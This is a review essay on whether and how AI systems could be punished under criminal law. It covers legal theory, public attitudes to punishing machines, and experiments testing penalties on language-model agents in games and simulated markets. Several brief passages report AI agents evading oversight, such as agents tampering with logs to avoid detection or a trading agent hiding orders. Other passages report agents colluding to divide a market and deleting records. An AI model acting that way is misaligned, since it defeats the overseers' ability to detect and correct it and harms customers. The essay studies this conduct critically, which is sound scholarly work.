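In *Officer, arrest that robot!*, an extract from his book on automation, Kaplan (2015) imagines a judge devising a sentence for a household robot. The robot learns partly by watching people, and it has recently seen a passer-by win a crowd's approval by holding down a purse snatcher. While on an errand for its owner, it sees a man struggle with a woman and take her purse. It wrestles him to the ground and calls the police. The man and woman turn out to be a married couple who were fighting over the car keys.

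In one hypothetical case, a robot whose owner had only asked for coffee injures a man during a purse-snatching episode. The manufacturer shows that it took proper care and that nothing like this had happened in millions of hours of use. The judge finds a precedent in the American slave codes, which treated enslaved people as property but punished them, and not their owners, for their crimes. He orders the robot's memory erased to remove the episode and orders the robot to serve the injured man for twelve months.

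Neither part of the sentence does much to punish the robot. Erasing its memory corrects the robot but also leaves it unable to connect the penalty with the assault. The year of service compensates the victim at the owner's expense. Kaplan acknowledges this problem by asking whether the judge has done justice to the robot or only punished its owner.

Kaplan argues that a punishment should interfere with the offender's goals. Prison works on people who want liberty, and fines work on companies because they aim to make money. A robot programmed to pursue goals will change its behaviour when it meets obstacles, whether or not it has feelings about them. This test is useful, but the sentence imposed by Kaplan's own judge fails it, because a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee can fetch it just as well for the man it knocked down. To punish the robot in Kaplan's sense, the court would have to find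 out what goal it was pursuing and make assault a worse way of achieving it.

### The guilty-mind objection

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. The defendant must have intended the harm, known that it would happen or been reckless, though negligence is sometimes enough. The obvious objection to convicting an AI system is that it has no mind, so a court that convicted it of an intentional crime would ignore the definition of the offence. A broader version of the objection is that a machine cannot weigh reasons and so cannot show the disregard for other people that criminal law exists to condemn.

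Abbott and Sarch give three replies. The simplest is that a court could attribute a person's intention, such as a developer's, to an AI system, as the law already does for companies. If an employee commits fraud in the course of the job and partly for the company's benefit, a court can attribute the employee's intention to the company under a doctrine called *respondeat superior*. But in a hard AI crime no human had a guilty mind, so there is no guilty intention to attribute, and where a guilty human does exist, the court can convict that person instead.

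Abbott and Sarch's second reply is to create offences of *strict liability*, which require no guilty mind. The philosopher Antony Duff objects to such offences because they condemn innocent people as wrongdoers. Abbott and Sarch answer that this injustice does not arise for a machine with no interests. Strict liability still requires a voluntary act, usually understood as a movement guided by conscious thought. A legislature could get round this requirement by giving AI systems a legal duty to avoid certain harms and convicting them for failing in it. Abbott and Sarch admit that the public might take convictions less seriously if they required no fault, and condemnation was meant to be one of the main benefits of a conviction.

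The most interesting reply defines the guilty mind by what it leads an agent to do. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, someone who intends an outcome keeps adjusting their behaviour to bring it about. If a driverless car steers towards a pedestrian, and steers towards him again when he jumps aside, a court could reasonably say that it intends to hit him. Similarly, an agent could be said to know that a database is live if it says so when asked, plans accordingly and changes its plan on learning otherwise. If the database agent's first command failed and it looked for another way to delete the records, that would be evidence that it intended to delete them, but not that it knew they were live.

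To explain what makes such a state culpable, Abbott and Sarch say that criminal law mostly judges whether conduct shows too little regard for the interests the law protects, rather than what someone privately feels. Corporations can be judged by this standard. If a company learns from its staff that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water and carries on as before, it has given the town's safety too little weight in its procedures. An AI system that can take account of human interests and legal rules, but acts as though they hardly mattered, could be culpable in the same legal sense, though Abbott and Sarch do not claim that it would be morally responsible.

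This reply is enough to defeat the claim that convicting a machine is nonsense. Courts already infer intentions from behaviour, and today's agents leave far more evidence of their planning than the systems of 2019 did, even if their written reasoning is not always reliable. But a defendant needs more than intention to be fit for trial. Nerantzi and Sartor point out that young children also act intentionally, and the law excuses them because they cannot yet respond properly to moral reasons. In their view, an AI system that maximises its own score responds only to reasons of self-interest. Modern language models complicate the comparison with children because they can explain why theft is wrong better than most adults, although a model may be able to explain a moral reason without being moved by it.

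A sceptic could also say that there is always a guilty human if investigators look hard enough. Abbott and Sarch reply that this would mean criminalising momentary inattention and small errors of judgement, and having police search developers' offices for them. They are right that a decent legal system should leave some harms without a human culprit. But the law need not treat the machine as the culprit instead, since it could also call the event an accident and compensate the victims.

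### Whom a conviction would deter

The main benefit Abbott and Sarch expect from punishing an AI system is general deterrence, in which punishing one offender discourages others. They expect it to deter developers, owners and users, because a court that destroys an AI system also destroys the income from it. They presume that convicting one AI system would have no effect on other AI systems, because nobody designs them to respond to criminal penalties.

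Punishing the AI therefore deters by imposing losses on its owner, and in that respect it is a sanction on the owner. Wilf-Townsend showed in criticizing the FTC's deletion orders that a model's cost bears no relation to the harm it has done, whereas a fine on the owner could be set to match that harm.

Deterring people from hard AI crimes is especially difficult because, by definition, everyone involved has already taken reasonable care and could not have foreseen the harm. The threat of losing the system can only persuade them to take more than reasonable care or to stop using the system. That might be good for very dangerous systems, and people defend strict liability on similar grounds, but for a shopping assistant it would mostly raise the price. The threat cannot deter anyone if the program is abandoned software with no owner.

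The other benefit is condemnation. A conviction is a public statement that the victim was wronged and that the victim's rights matter. It may also satisfy people who want to see the machine punished, though Abbott and Sarch warn that a popular punishment can still be unjust. They also worry that convicting an AI system might suggest it is an actor on a par with a human being.

### Why Abbott and Sarch decide against it

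Abbott and Sarch argue that a court could coherently convict an AI system but should not. In their view, punishment must do more good than harm, respect limits such as the ban on punishing people more than they deserve, and work better than the alternatives. They think punishing AI could respect those limits, but they reject it after weighing its drawbacks against other remedies.

A court can charge only a legal person, so the law would have to make AI systems legal persons of some sort. The law could give them duties without rights, but Abbott and Sarch fear that rights would follow, as they did for American companies, which the Supreme Court has allowed to claim freedom of political speech and, in some cases, religious belief. Trials would need expensive expert evidence on what the system intended. Owners who had done nothing wrong would lose valuable property, though they would lose less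 if the system were reprogrammed than if it were destroyed. People might also trust AI systems too much after seeing the state treat them as responsible.

They prefer to extend the law that applies to people. New offences could cover failing to design, test or monitor an AI system responsibly. Every system could also have a "Responsible Person" who answers for it. For a commercial product this would be the manufacturer or supplier, and for other systems the owner, then the developer and finally the user. American company law offers a precedent. It requires senior executives to vouch for certain financial filings, so that a company cannot appoint a junior employee to take the blame.

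The Responsible Person would face prosecution for neglecting specific duties of supervision. If that person had fulfilled every duty and harm still occurred, there would be no conviction, so the proposal does not entirely close the gap. Abbott and Sarch consider closing it with strict criminal liability but have serious reservations about convicting people without fault. Under their proposal, victims could still get money from an insurance fund modeled on the American program for rare vaccine injuries, which is funded by a tax on vaccines and compensates people regardless of who was to blame.

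This seems to me the right order of priorities

, because a bereaved family needs money and an explanation more than it needs a guilty verdict against a shopping program.

### A sanction in the machine's own sums

Nerantzi and Sartor want to deter AI systems with the threat of punishment, without treating them as blameworthy. In their view, arguments about guilt have distracted lawyers from the more practical problem that nothing in the law deters the AI system itself. Economists often describe criminals as people who weigh the expected gains from a crime against the expected losses. An AI system could fit this description exactly, although many human offenders fit it poorly. Nerantzi and Sartor call such a system a *machina economica*, after *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory.

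Their example is a trading agent whose only goal is profit. It may discover "spoofing", which means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them before they go through. Honest trading earns it 2 units. Manipulation earns 10 if nobody notices and 8 if somebody does, because detection damages its reputation. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected value of manipulation is

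0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6,

so the agent manipulates the market. Now add a sanction of 100 for detected manipulation. The expected value becomes

0.2 × (8 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4,

and the agent trades honestly. On these figures any sanction above 38 would be enough, because 9.6 − 0.2 × 38 = 2.

Nerantzi and Sartor do not regard this as punishment in the strict sense. They treat the sanction as a price that the agent takes into account before it acts, under a regime separate from criminal law. The agent's user might have to pay it even if not at fault, and guilty people would remain liable under the ordinary law. The price has to exceed both the harm and the offender's gain, since the aim is to prevent manipulation altogether. It should still have a limit, because investigators can accuse the wrong agent and breaking a rule is occasionally justified, as in an emergency.

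Nerantzi and Sartor accept that a developer could program the agent never to manipulate the market. They favour prices instead, partly because a single calculation can then handle every kind of law. Civil law sometimes lets a useful factory stay open if it pays for its pollution, and an agent with an absolute ban on polluting could not make that trade. This argument is reasonable for pollution but much weaker for market manipulation, because they want to eliminate manipulation and a ban would do that more directly.

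The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot influence its chance of being caught. If hiding its orders lowers that chance from 20 to 5 per cent, the expected payoff from manipulation is 0.05 × (−92) + 0.95 × 10 = 4.9, even with the sanction of 100. Manipulation is again the better choice if hiding reduces this payoff by less than 2.9 units. This is a realistic worry, because some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their logs to avoid detection. A sanction set on the assumption that the agent cannot hide its orders may teach a more capable agent to hide them.

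Someone also has to make the agent take the sanction into account. Today's language models have no explicit table of values to which a legislator could add a penalty, so they would have to learn about it through training or instructions. Nerantzi and Sartor would require organisations that use a *machina economica* to maintain a mechanism for this. A current research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law takes a similar approach and treats AI agents as actors somewhere between persons and things. Under this approach, agents can be deterred but never punished, and the proposal becomes a duty on people, who alone could be punished for failing to build in the mechanism or for delegating carelessly.

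### Punishment without harm

The Gradient defends the idea that a machine could deserve blame, which Nerantzi and Sartor give up. The essay is about future military robots that can tell soldiers from civilians and learn from criticism. They would feel no pain, and their moral abilities would be limited to their work. They would have "machine guilt", an internal state that records that an action was wrong and how serious it was, and causes the robot to revise its future choices. Such a robot could recognise its fault and tell its critics that it was changing, which according to the essay is enough for it to deserve blame.

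The essay concedes that punishment may by definition require harm, so it uses "punishment*" to mean disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation without seriously harming it. Punishing people is supposed to deter, restore trust, condemn the act and teach offenders and others not to repeat it. If punishing people really does these things, the essay argues, punishment* can do them too. It considers the robot's case morally easier because the robot, unlike people, doesn't have to feel the pain of guilt to improve. The essay adds that anyone disappointed that the robot doesn't suffer should question their own motives.

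That last point is a good one, and it challenges Sparrow's position. If suffering matters only as a means to reform, a machine that reforms without suffering is an improvement. But the essay raises an objection that it does not fully answer. Engineers could design the robot to revise its choices as soon as someone tells it that it has done wrong, with no punishment* at all. The essay says that the choice depends on how closely we want to follow human practice. Punishment* is therefore optional for the robot, and destroying the robot would prevent it from learning anything.

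The remaining argument concerns the message that punishment would send to people. The essay suggests that punishing* a robot for a war crime would show the enemy that their lives count. A grieving family might well see it instead as an army scrapping equipment in place of an apology. An inquiry into the commander's decision and compensation for the deaths would be more convincing evidence that those lives count.

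### The dilemma about moral status

These proposals all face the same dilemma. If nothing can harm an AI system, punishment cannot make it worse off. If something can harm it, its interests count, and it needs protection against unjust punishment.

Abbott and Sarch think existing AI systems have no feelings or well-being. This helps them defend strict liability, because convicting a machine without fault does not wrong it if it has no interests. But for the same reason, a penalty cannot hurt a guilty machine, so the sentence is empty as punishment.

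They suggest several replies. One is that Hart's definition requires only consequences that people *normally* consider unpleasant. The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to be convicted and imprisoned for political reasons, but his sentence was still a punishment. Shutting down an AI system might count as punishment in the same way. But Breivik was a person with a life to lose, whatever he said he wanted, and prison is normally unpleasant for people.

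Abbott and Sarch also suggest that an AI system might have interests without having feelings. The philosopher Philippa Foot held that things can be good or bad for a plant, given how plants of its kind live and grow. A program also has functions, and damage can stop it performing them. But Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that real interests require desires and at least some awareness. Even if Foot is right about plants, pulling one up does not punish it, so interests of this kind do not seem to be enough. Abbott and Sarch think a stronger reply may be to convict the machine without punishing it, which would still condemn it. Their last resort is to call the measure punishment, even if the idea is confused, because doing so might have good effects.

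Defenders of AI punishment can point out that courts regularly punish companies, which feel nothing either. Lord Thurlow, an English lord chancellor, is supposed to have complained that a corporation has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked", but fines still work on corporations.

Criminal penalties for corporations work because they affect people who can change how the company behaves. Shareholders lose money and managers may lose bonuses or jobs, and the company's decisions are made up of these people's decisions. An AI system's owner may also lose money when a court orders the system deleted, but the owner is outside the system, and a court can fine the owner directly. If no owner or developer can be found, the comparison with companies fails completely because nobody is left to feel the penalty. An AI-run company that owned property would be different because it would at least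 have something to lose.

The other half of the dilemma would apply if an AI system could suffer or had interests of its own. Abbott and Sarch acknowledge in passing that making it suffer merely to deter others would then seem unfair, as it would with an animal. The system would need a fair hearing, someone to argue its defence, a sentence in proportion to what it did and protection against punishment for another copy's act. Deleting Internal Model 1, for example, would have destroyed the agents that refused to attack Hugging Face along with those that took part.

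To be fit for punishment, a defendant must be able both to suffer and to understand the law. We protect dogs from cruelty because they can suffer, but we do not put them on trial because they cannot understand a law. Present language models may be able to discuss the law without being able to suffer. A machine with both capacities would have a strong claim to rights as well as duties.

The slave codes in Kaplan's story show the harm that law can do when it imposes duties without rights. They held enslaved people responsible for crimes but treated them as property when their rights were at stake. Nobody has established that any AI system has the full moral claims that enslaved people had as human beings, but a law that gave AI systems duties and no rights would repeat the same legal arrangement, and it would be harmless only if the systems had no interests.

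A court that cannot settle whether an AI has interests has good reason to choose measures it can undo. If it orders a dangerous model's weights into locked storage, the public's safety depends on how secure the storage is, but someone can still reconsider the model's treatment if evidence of its interests emerges, which would be impossible after deletion.

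## The public's wish to see a machine punished

Some legal scholars defend punishing AI systems because it might help the people who were injured or who saw it happen, even if nothing a court did could make the systems themselves worse off. Experiments can test this claim, unlike most arguments about what a machine deserves.

### Pigs, sharks and forfeited objects

Courts have punished defendants without human minds before. In June 1494 the authorities in a French village arrested a young pig for killing a baby in its cradle. Witnesses testified on oath, and the judge had the pig hanged so that "an example may be made and justice maintained". *Governing "Things"* (Wilson, 2024), a legal history of such cases, also describes the English *deodand*, which was any movable possession, living or not, that had directly caused someone's death. The king took it from its owner and sold it, and to appease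 God's anger his almoner gave the money to the poor rather than to the dead person's family.

The judge in the pig's case wanted to set an example, presumably for people who kept pigs. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the law had pursued objects to satisfy a passion for revenge. *Till I can get my satisfaction*, a review by Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) of research on the public's wish to punish AI, reports that the scholar Watson saw the animal trials as a last resort for judges who had nothing satisfactory to offer.

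Wilson thinks the punishments had less to do with the guilt of the animal or object than with the psychology of the punisher. He relies on experiments by Geoffrey Goodwin and Adam Benforado about sharks that had killed someone. Participants were more willing to accept a painful death for the guilty shark than for an identical shark that had harmed nobody. Both sharks were going to die anyway, so a wish to keep swimmers safe cannot explain the difference. Participants were also much more willing to inflict pain if the shark had killed a 10-year-old girl than if it had killed a 48-year-old paedophile. But most people probably believe that sharks can feel pain, so these results do not show what people want done to software.

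### Danaher's retribution gap

*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) argues that robots could leave the wish to punish without a proper target. When someone is hurt, people look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it. A robot is not fit for that kind of blame, and the people who built and used it may have done nothing wrong. Danaher calls this mismatch a *retribution gap* and thinks it is much harder to close than the other legal gaps that robots create. A legislature can require manufacturers to pay for every accident, but that would not mean that an engineer who had been careful deserved to suffer.

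Kraaijeveld replies in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) that people should distrust the desire for retribution. He uses a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by showing that it comes from an unreliable source. If he is right, victims of a blameless accident are not owed someone to blame. They may still want someone to blame, and one could argue for punishing machines on that basis alone.

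### Mulligan's argument for revenge

Mulligan (2018), in *Revenge against Robots*, argues that victims want something besides money. She imagines a society in which a generous charity quickly pays everyone who is hit by a car at least as much as a court would have awarded. The victim is no worse off financially, but most people would still find it frustrating that the driver has walked away and may never think about the accident again.

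Mulligan uses "satisfaction" to mean restoring the victim's standing in relation to the wrongdoer. Revenge, an apology or a public judgment can each provide it. Some people sue for a token sum because they want a court to say that they were wronged, as the singer Taylor Swift did when she won one dollar from a man who had groped her. Unlike retribution, satisfaction depends on the effect on the victim rather than on what the wrongdoer deserves, so Mulligan does not need to show that a robot is guilty.

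Mulligan's main example is a gardening robot that learns from experience and starts breaking windows instead of pruning bushes. No other robot of its kind does this, and its programmers cannot explain it. She thinks it is most accurate to say that the robot caused the damage. The law can make the manufacturer pay, but the owner of the windows cannot simply decide to feel satisfied by that. If action against the robot would help, and the robot feels neither pain nor shame, she sees no reason to spare it. She wants an official or public procedure, because a robot may be unable to acknowledge what it did in a way that people would value.

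The example depends on only one robot having gone wrong. Mulligan accepts that people may reasonably blame the developer when many similar devices make the same error, as is usually the case with today's language models because their copies share the same weights. Her argument fits a machine with its own history much better than it fits a single running copy of a commercial model.

She also makes her support for punishing robots conditional on whether it gives people the right kind of psychological benefit. Whether it does is an empirical question that no one had studied directly when she wrote.

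### Wanting a punishment that will not work

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest of these studies, with 3,315 US residents recruited online. Each participant read about one harmful act in medicine or war. The agent responsible was an AI program, a robot or a human, and was described as either supervised by a person or completely autonomous.

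Participants rated how much they wanted to punish the agent on a four-point scale from 0 to 3. The average was 1.42 for AI programs and robots and 2.41 for humans. They wanted to punish autonomous agents somewhat more than supervised ones. They wanted to punish the machines even though they thought the machines had little awareness of what they were doing, with an average rating of 0.54.

Before reading the story, the participants assigned to a machine also answered questions about punishing machines in general, on a scale from −2 to 2. They doubted that punishment would give a machine its just deserts (−0.89) or deter it from future offences (−0.75). They thought it more likely that a machine could learn from its mistakes (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own property (−0.96), without which a court could not take anything from them. A smaller study with 244 people, chosen to resemble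 the US population, gave similar results.

These are averages, and a significant number of participants wanted no punishment for machines. Those who expected punishment to deter the machine tended to want more of it, with a correlation of 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The participants were therefore partly consistent, although most wanted some punishment while doubting it would work.

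Lima and colleagues suggest that people may really want the machine reformed. Their data give this little support, because belief in a machine's ability to reform had almost no correlation with the wish to punish it (−0.02). They also make the more promising suggestion that some participants may have wanted to show other people that the act was wrong. They had asked participants only whether punishment would deter the machine itself.

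People do more than recommend punishment for machines in surveys; they sometimes give up money to punish one. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program offered participants an unfair share of some money. Participants gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, and later recognised that money meant nothing to it. They may have acted on an impulse they would have rejected after a moment's thought, and such an impulse is a weak basis for a criminal sentence.

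Researchers know even less about which punishments the public would recognise. One earlier study asked whether an engineer should be punished after an accident and whether the self-driving car should be "destroyed", as if these were equivalent. Ungless and colleagues point out that destroying a car looks more like punishment than deleting a copy of a program does. They also cite evidence that people do not regard being switched off as inherently harmful to a machine. If so, a court could delete the database agent's model, and the victims might still feel that nothing had happened to the agent. If the law does less than the public expects, the result is what Ungless and colleagues call a "satisfaction gap". They say nobody yet knows how large this gap is.

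### Whether punishing a machine satisfies anyone

In a series of experiments, Eng and Yam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, found that participants judged machines capable of wrongdoing and punished them for it, but felt less sense of justice afterwards than participants who had punished a human. Two follow-up studies replicated some of these results.

This is the most direct evidence against Mulligan's proposal, but it does not refute it, because Eng and Yam compared punishing a machine with punishing a person. When no person is at fault, the alternative to punishing the machine is to punish nobody, and a weak sense of justice may be better than none.

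Research on human offenders suggests why punishing a machine might bring little satisfaction. Mulligan herself cites a study in which victims found revenge satisfying when the offender both suffered and recognised that they were suffering because of the earlier wrong. In a working paper on revenge, Andras Molnar and colleagues found that people who would otherwise punish harshly accepted a milder punishment if they could tell the offender the reason for it. They found very little evidence that people simply wanted offenders to suffer. Communicating the reason apparently mattered more to people than causing pain, and that requires an offender who can understand it.

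A language model such as the database agent would probably write a well-phrased apology if told that it had destroyed a customer's business. But it would apologize just as readily for an accident that was not its fault, so the customer would learn little about remorse from the apology. A human apology means more, partly because people find it hard to apologize.

Revenge can also make victims feel worse. Mulligan reports research by Kevin Carlsmith and colleagues in which people expected revenge to make them feel better, but it kept them thinking about the person they had punished. Putting an AI system on trial for two years might do the same to a bereaved family.

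### What injured people get now

Few victims of AI systems receive much redress. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,060 incidents from a public database of harms and controversies involving AI. They read 200 cases closely to develop a list of ten types of response, then used a language model to classify the whole set. Its classifications matched those of human coders for 87 per cent of the responses in a test sample. The table shows eight of the ten types, and one incident can count in several rows.

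| Response | Incidents | Share of all 1,060 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51.0% | Tesla released a car's logs to suggest that the driver was at fault |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% | A journalist exposed deepfake pornography in South Korean schools |
| Legal action begun | 176 | 16.6% | A mother sued Character AI after her son's suicide |
| Content removed or product recalled | 121 | 11.4% | Tesla recalled about 50,000 cars with an "Assertive" driving mode |
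| Fine, prosecution or other penalty | 114 | 10.8% | Sweden's privacy regulator fined the police for using Clearview AI's face recognition |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 10.6% | LinkedIn revised an algorithm that was biased about names |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% | DoorDash paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit over tips |
| Product or feature withdrawn for good | 47 | 4.4% | Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay |

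The database relies mainly on news reports, so it misses private settlements and probably contains too many famous cases. Some of the lawsuits were also unfinished. Even so, the figures suggest that companies change their systems more often than they pay victims. The most common response was a statement, a category in which Xiao and colleagues include denials and excuses as well as apologies.

These figures weaken the argument that punishing machines serves victims. Mulligan's pedestrian had been paid in full and still felt that something was missing, but most people in the database have no reported payment. For them, compensation should come before the deletion of a model.

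Money may also satisfy people more than Mulligan's story suggests. *Why we don't always punish* reports experiments in which participants had little desire to punish once the victim had been compensated enough. When free to choose, they compensated themselves and punished the offender only lightly. They considered compensation a workable way to restore justice even for serious offences. However, the wrongdoers were humans rather than machines, and losing money in an experiment is very different from losing a child.

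### The firm behind the machine

A victim can seek satisfaction from the company as well as from its model. The company can pay the victim, explain what went wrong and send a senior person to apologise, and a court can publicly declare the company at fault. Ungless and colleagues doubt that punishing a developer instead of the AI would satisfy people, but they base this on Mulligan's argument and describe no experiment that compares the two punishments. Lima and colleagues leave open whether punishing a manufacturer would reduce the wish to punish its machine. Their participants wanted the manufacturer and the other people and organisations involved to be punished as well as the machine.

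The more serious objection is that publicly punishing the machine could mislead people about who was at fault, as when a company shifts the blame to its model. Roman law had a similar procedure, *noxal surrender*, which let the owner of an animal that had caused damage hand it over to the victim and be free of further liability. This benefited owners whose animals were worth less than the damage they had caused.

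There is some evidence that delegating to machines already shields people from blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* reports experiments in which people were judged more leniently for a task that turned out badly if they had delegated it to an artificial agent rather than a human. Companies may try to exploit this. Air Canada tried to deny responsibility for wrong information that its chatbot had given a customer, but it lost the case because it was as responsible for the chatbot as for the rest of its website.

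Defenders of punishing machines reply that people can still be held liable too. *Robot Criminals*, a law review article, argues that convicting a robot can ease the emotional harm to its victims without reducing the liability of its manufacturers, trainers and owners. The proposal covers only robots that can make moral decisions, act on them and communicate their reasons. In a hard AI crime, where no human is at fault, the robot may also be the only party that can be convicted.

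This is legally correct, since a court can convict two defendants for the same harm. But the public may lose interest in the maker after seeing the machine condemned, even though the maker is still liable. Nobody has shown that this would happen, and *Hiding Behind Machines* is about delegating to machines, not punishing them. An experiment could test this by telling some participants that the company had paid and apologised, others that it had deleted the model, and others that it had done both, then asking each group how satisfied they were and how much they still blamed the company.

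Until someone runs it, the safer course is to settle the company's responsibility before deciding what to do with the model. That order also protects the victim's case, because no one can examine a deleted model for signs of what its developer did wrong.

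## Penalties announced to AI models and imposed between AI agents

Most participants in Lima and colleagues' survey doubted that punishment would deter a machine, and DeBardeleben argues that an AI agent has nothing at stake when it takes a shortcut. Researchers have begun to test such claims by threatening language models with penalties or fining them, then watching what they do.

A model can face a penalty in several settings. Someone can put a threat in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. An agent can play a repeated game in which a referee or the other players fine it, and it can look back at how much it was fined for cheating. Or a developer can subtract the penalty from the model's score during training. Deterrence is possible in the first two settings because the model can consider the penalty before it acts. Training can change a model's behavior even if the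 model doesn't expect a penalty.

### Threats in the prompt

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, argues that these agents already respond to legal incentives, including punishment. According to the paper, a penalty can influence an agent that was never trained on the law in question, or was even trained to give legal commands no weight of their own, as long as the penalty interferes with the agent's goals and the agent learns of it while working. The paper supports this with an interactive simulation in which readers can change the payoffs and see how real language models adapt. The simulation can illustrate the effect, but trying a few settings does not show how often it occurs or what the same model would have done without the threat.

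Suppose the database agent's instructions gain the line "If you delete a database without a backup, you will be shut down", and it now makes a backup in 95 of 100 trials, up from 70. The line has changed the agent's behavior, but a polite reminder to make backups might have worked just as well. To find out whether the penalty matters, an experimenter would have to compare the threat with a reminder that carries no penalty, and then vary the size of the penalty and the chance of detection. An agent that weighs penalties should skip the backup more often when the penalty is tiny or detection is rare. If it is equally careful under threat of a one-point fine and under threat of deletion, it is probably responding to the mention of backups rather than to the penalty.

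Even if a model's response were stronger under harsher penalties, that would not show that the model fears shutdown, or that it would behave the same way when detection looked unlikely. Language models learn from human writing, in which people who have been threatened tend to become careful, so a model may act carefully because that is how such a text usually continues. The customer need not care whether the model is afraid, but does need the effect to persist in real work with real temptations, and a short test with an invented threat cannot establish that.

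In a single conversation, an empty threat can also work as well as a real one, because no earlier round has shown the model whether anyone carries out the threat.

### Paying to punish free-riders

In economists' public-goods game, a group does best when everyone shares, but each player does best by keeping everything. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of seven language-model agents on this game over 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. If all seven agents gave everything, each received 32 tokens. But an agent got back only 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.23, of each token it gave, so it could do better by keeping its own tokens and still taking a share of what the others gave.

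Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Members of the sanctioning group received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on one another. One token bought either a reward that raised another member's payoff by 1 or a punishment that lowered it by 3.

Deterring an agent from withholding takes few tokens under these rules. In a full group of seven, an agent that withholds all 20 tokens gives up about 4.6 in returns from the fund, so it gains about 15.4. If the six others each spend one token to punish it, it loses 18, more than it gained. The agents could see their own decisions and everyone's results from the previous five rounds. The experimenters shuffled the names every round, so agents could not build reputations or retaliate against a particular agent for earlier rounds.

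The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, on which the design was based.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
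| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the opposite. Llama's agents contributed as much as people while hardly punishing anyone. The mere possibility of punishment may have kept them generous, or they may have been generous anyway. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the agents chose their own group, and a cooperative agent may both join the sanctioning group and contribute a lot.

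Punishment did not appear to raise contributions among the o3-mini agents in the table. They always joined the sanctioning group and punished more readily than Llama's agents, but their contributions stayed near 10 tokens from start to finish. The o1-mini agents mostly chose the group without sanctions. One agent in that group explained that it would give nothing because the others were unlikely to give more "without the threat or incentive of sanctions".

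All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may play differently. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using a public-goods game with and without a punishment stage. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens but lowered the agents' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model.

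Agents punished in one round were hardly more or less likely to punish others in the next (correlations between −0.13 and 0.12), whereas people often retaliate. The paper also reports that higher contributors received more punishment. Punishing them gives nobody a reason to contribute, so the fault may lie as much with the agents who punish as with those who are punished. The result is strong evidence against leaving agents to discipline one another, but weaker evidence that they would ignore correctly targeted penalties.

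### Fines in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) took away the agents' choice of whom to penalize. In their simulated market, two language models each run a firm, and both firms can make the same two products. Every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, and the price falls as total output rises. Each firm can make a different one of the products more cheaply than its rival, so both can raise their profits if each makes only its cheaper product. In the 2024 experiment on which this one was based, Lin and colleagues found that language models settle into this division without communicating.

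In Lin's version, the price of each product is 100 minus half its total output, and each firm pays 40 per unit to make one product and 50 to make the other. If the firms compete, economic theory predicts that each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, sells both at about 63, and earns about 1,444 per round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of one product, sells them at 70, and earns 1,800. Collusion therefore earns each firm about 356 more per round and raises the price customers pay.

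To deter a firm, a sanction must cost it at least 711 if the chance of being sanctioned is one in two, and about 3,560 if the chance is one in ten. This cost includes fines and profit lost during suspension.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three sets of rules. Under the first, the agents tried only to maximise profit. Under the second, their prompts also contained a "constitution" that prohibited collusion and market division, but nothing enforced it. Under the third, a program checked the published quantities, prices and market shares for signs of collusion. It could move a firm from good standing to a warning, then to a fine, then to suspension. The penalties were public, and every round each firm received a notice of its status, the penalties and how to regain good standing. A firm could do so by earning credits or when a penalty expired. The program never altered the quantities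 a firm chose.

The experimenters graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), according to how far each market departed from the competitive prediction. One measure is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. In the example above, competing firms would have 64 and 36 per cent of each product's sales, which gives a sum of 0.54. If the firms divide the products completely between them, the sum is 1, which is 86 per cent higher. Anything more than 80 per cent higher counts as severe.

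The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in six pairings, with 90 runs under each set of rules. The average grade fell from 3.1 without rules to 1.8 with enforced penalties, and severe collusion fell from 45 of the 90 runs to 5. The unenforced constitution brought no reliable improvement.

This is the best evidence so far that the prospect of a penalty can change what AI agents do, since the firms were still free to collude but mostly did so less. It also fits Kaplan's idea that a punishment should interfere with the offender's goals, because these agents were pursuing profit and the fines reduced it. The database agent earns no profit, so a fine would interfere with its goals only if someone had first told it to value money.

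But besides fines, the enforced rules included a notice every round, credits towards rehabilitation and periods of suspension, all of which the constitution lacked and any of which could account for some of the improvement. Sending the same notices without imposing fines would help separate the effect of the reminders from that of the penalties. An average of 1.8 is close to what the experimenters call moderate collusion, so much collusion remained. Detection was easy because every firm's output was public. The three models are small, fast versions from 2025, and a more capable model might comply more readily or find a form of collusion that the program did not check for.

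### A penalty in the learning rule

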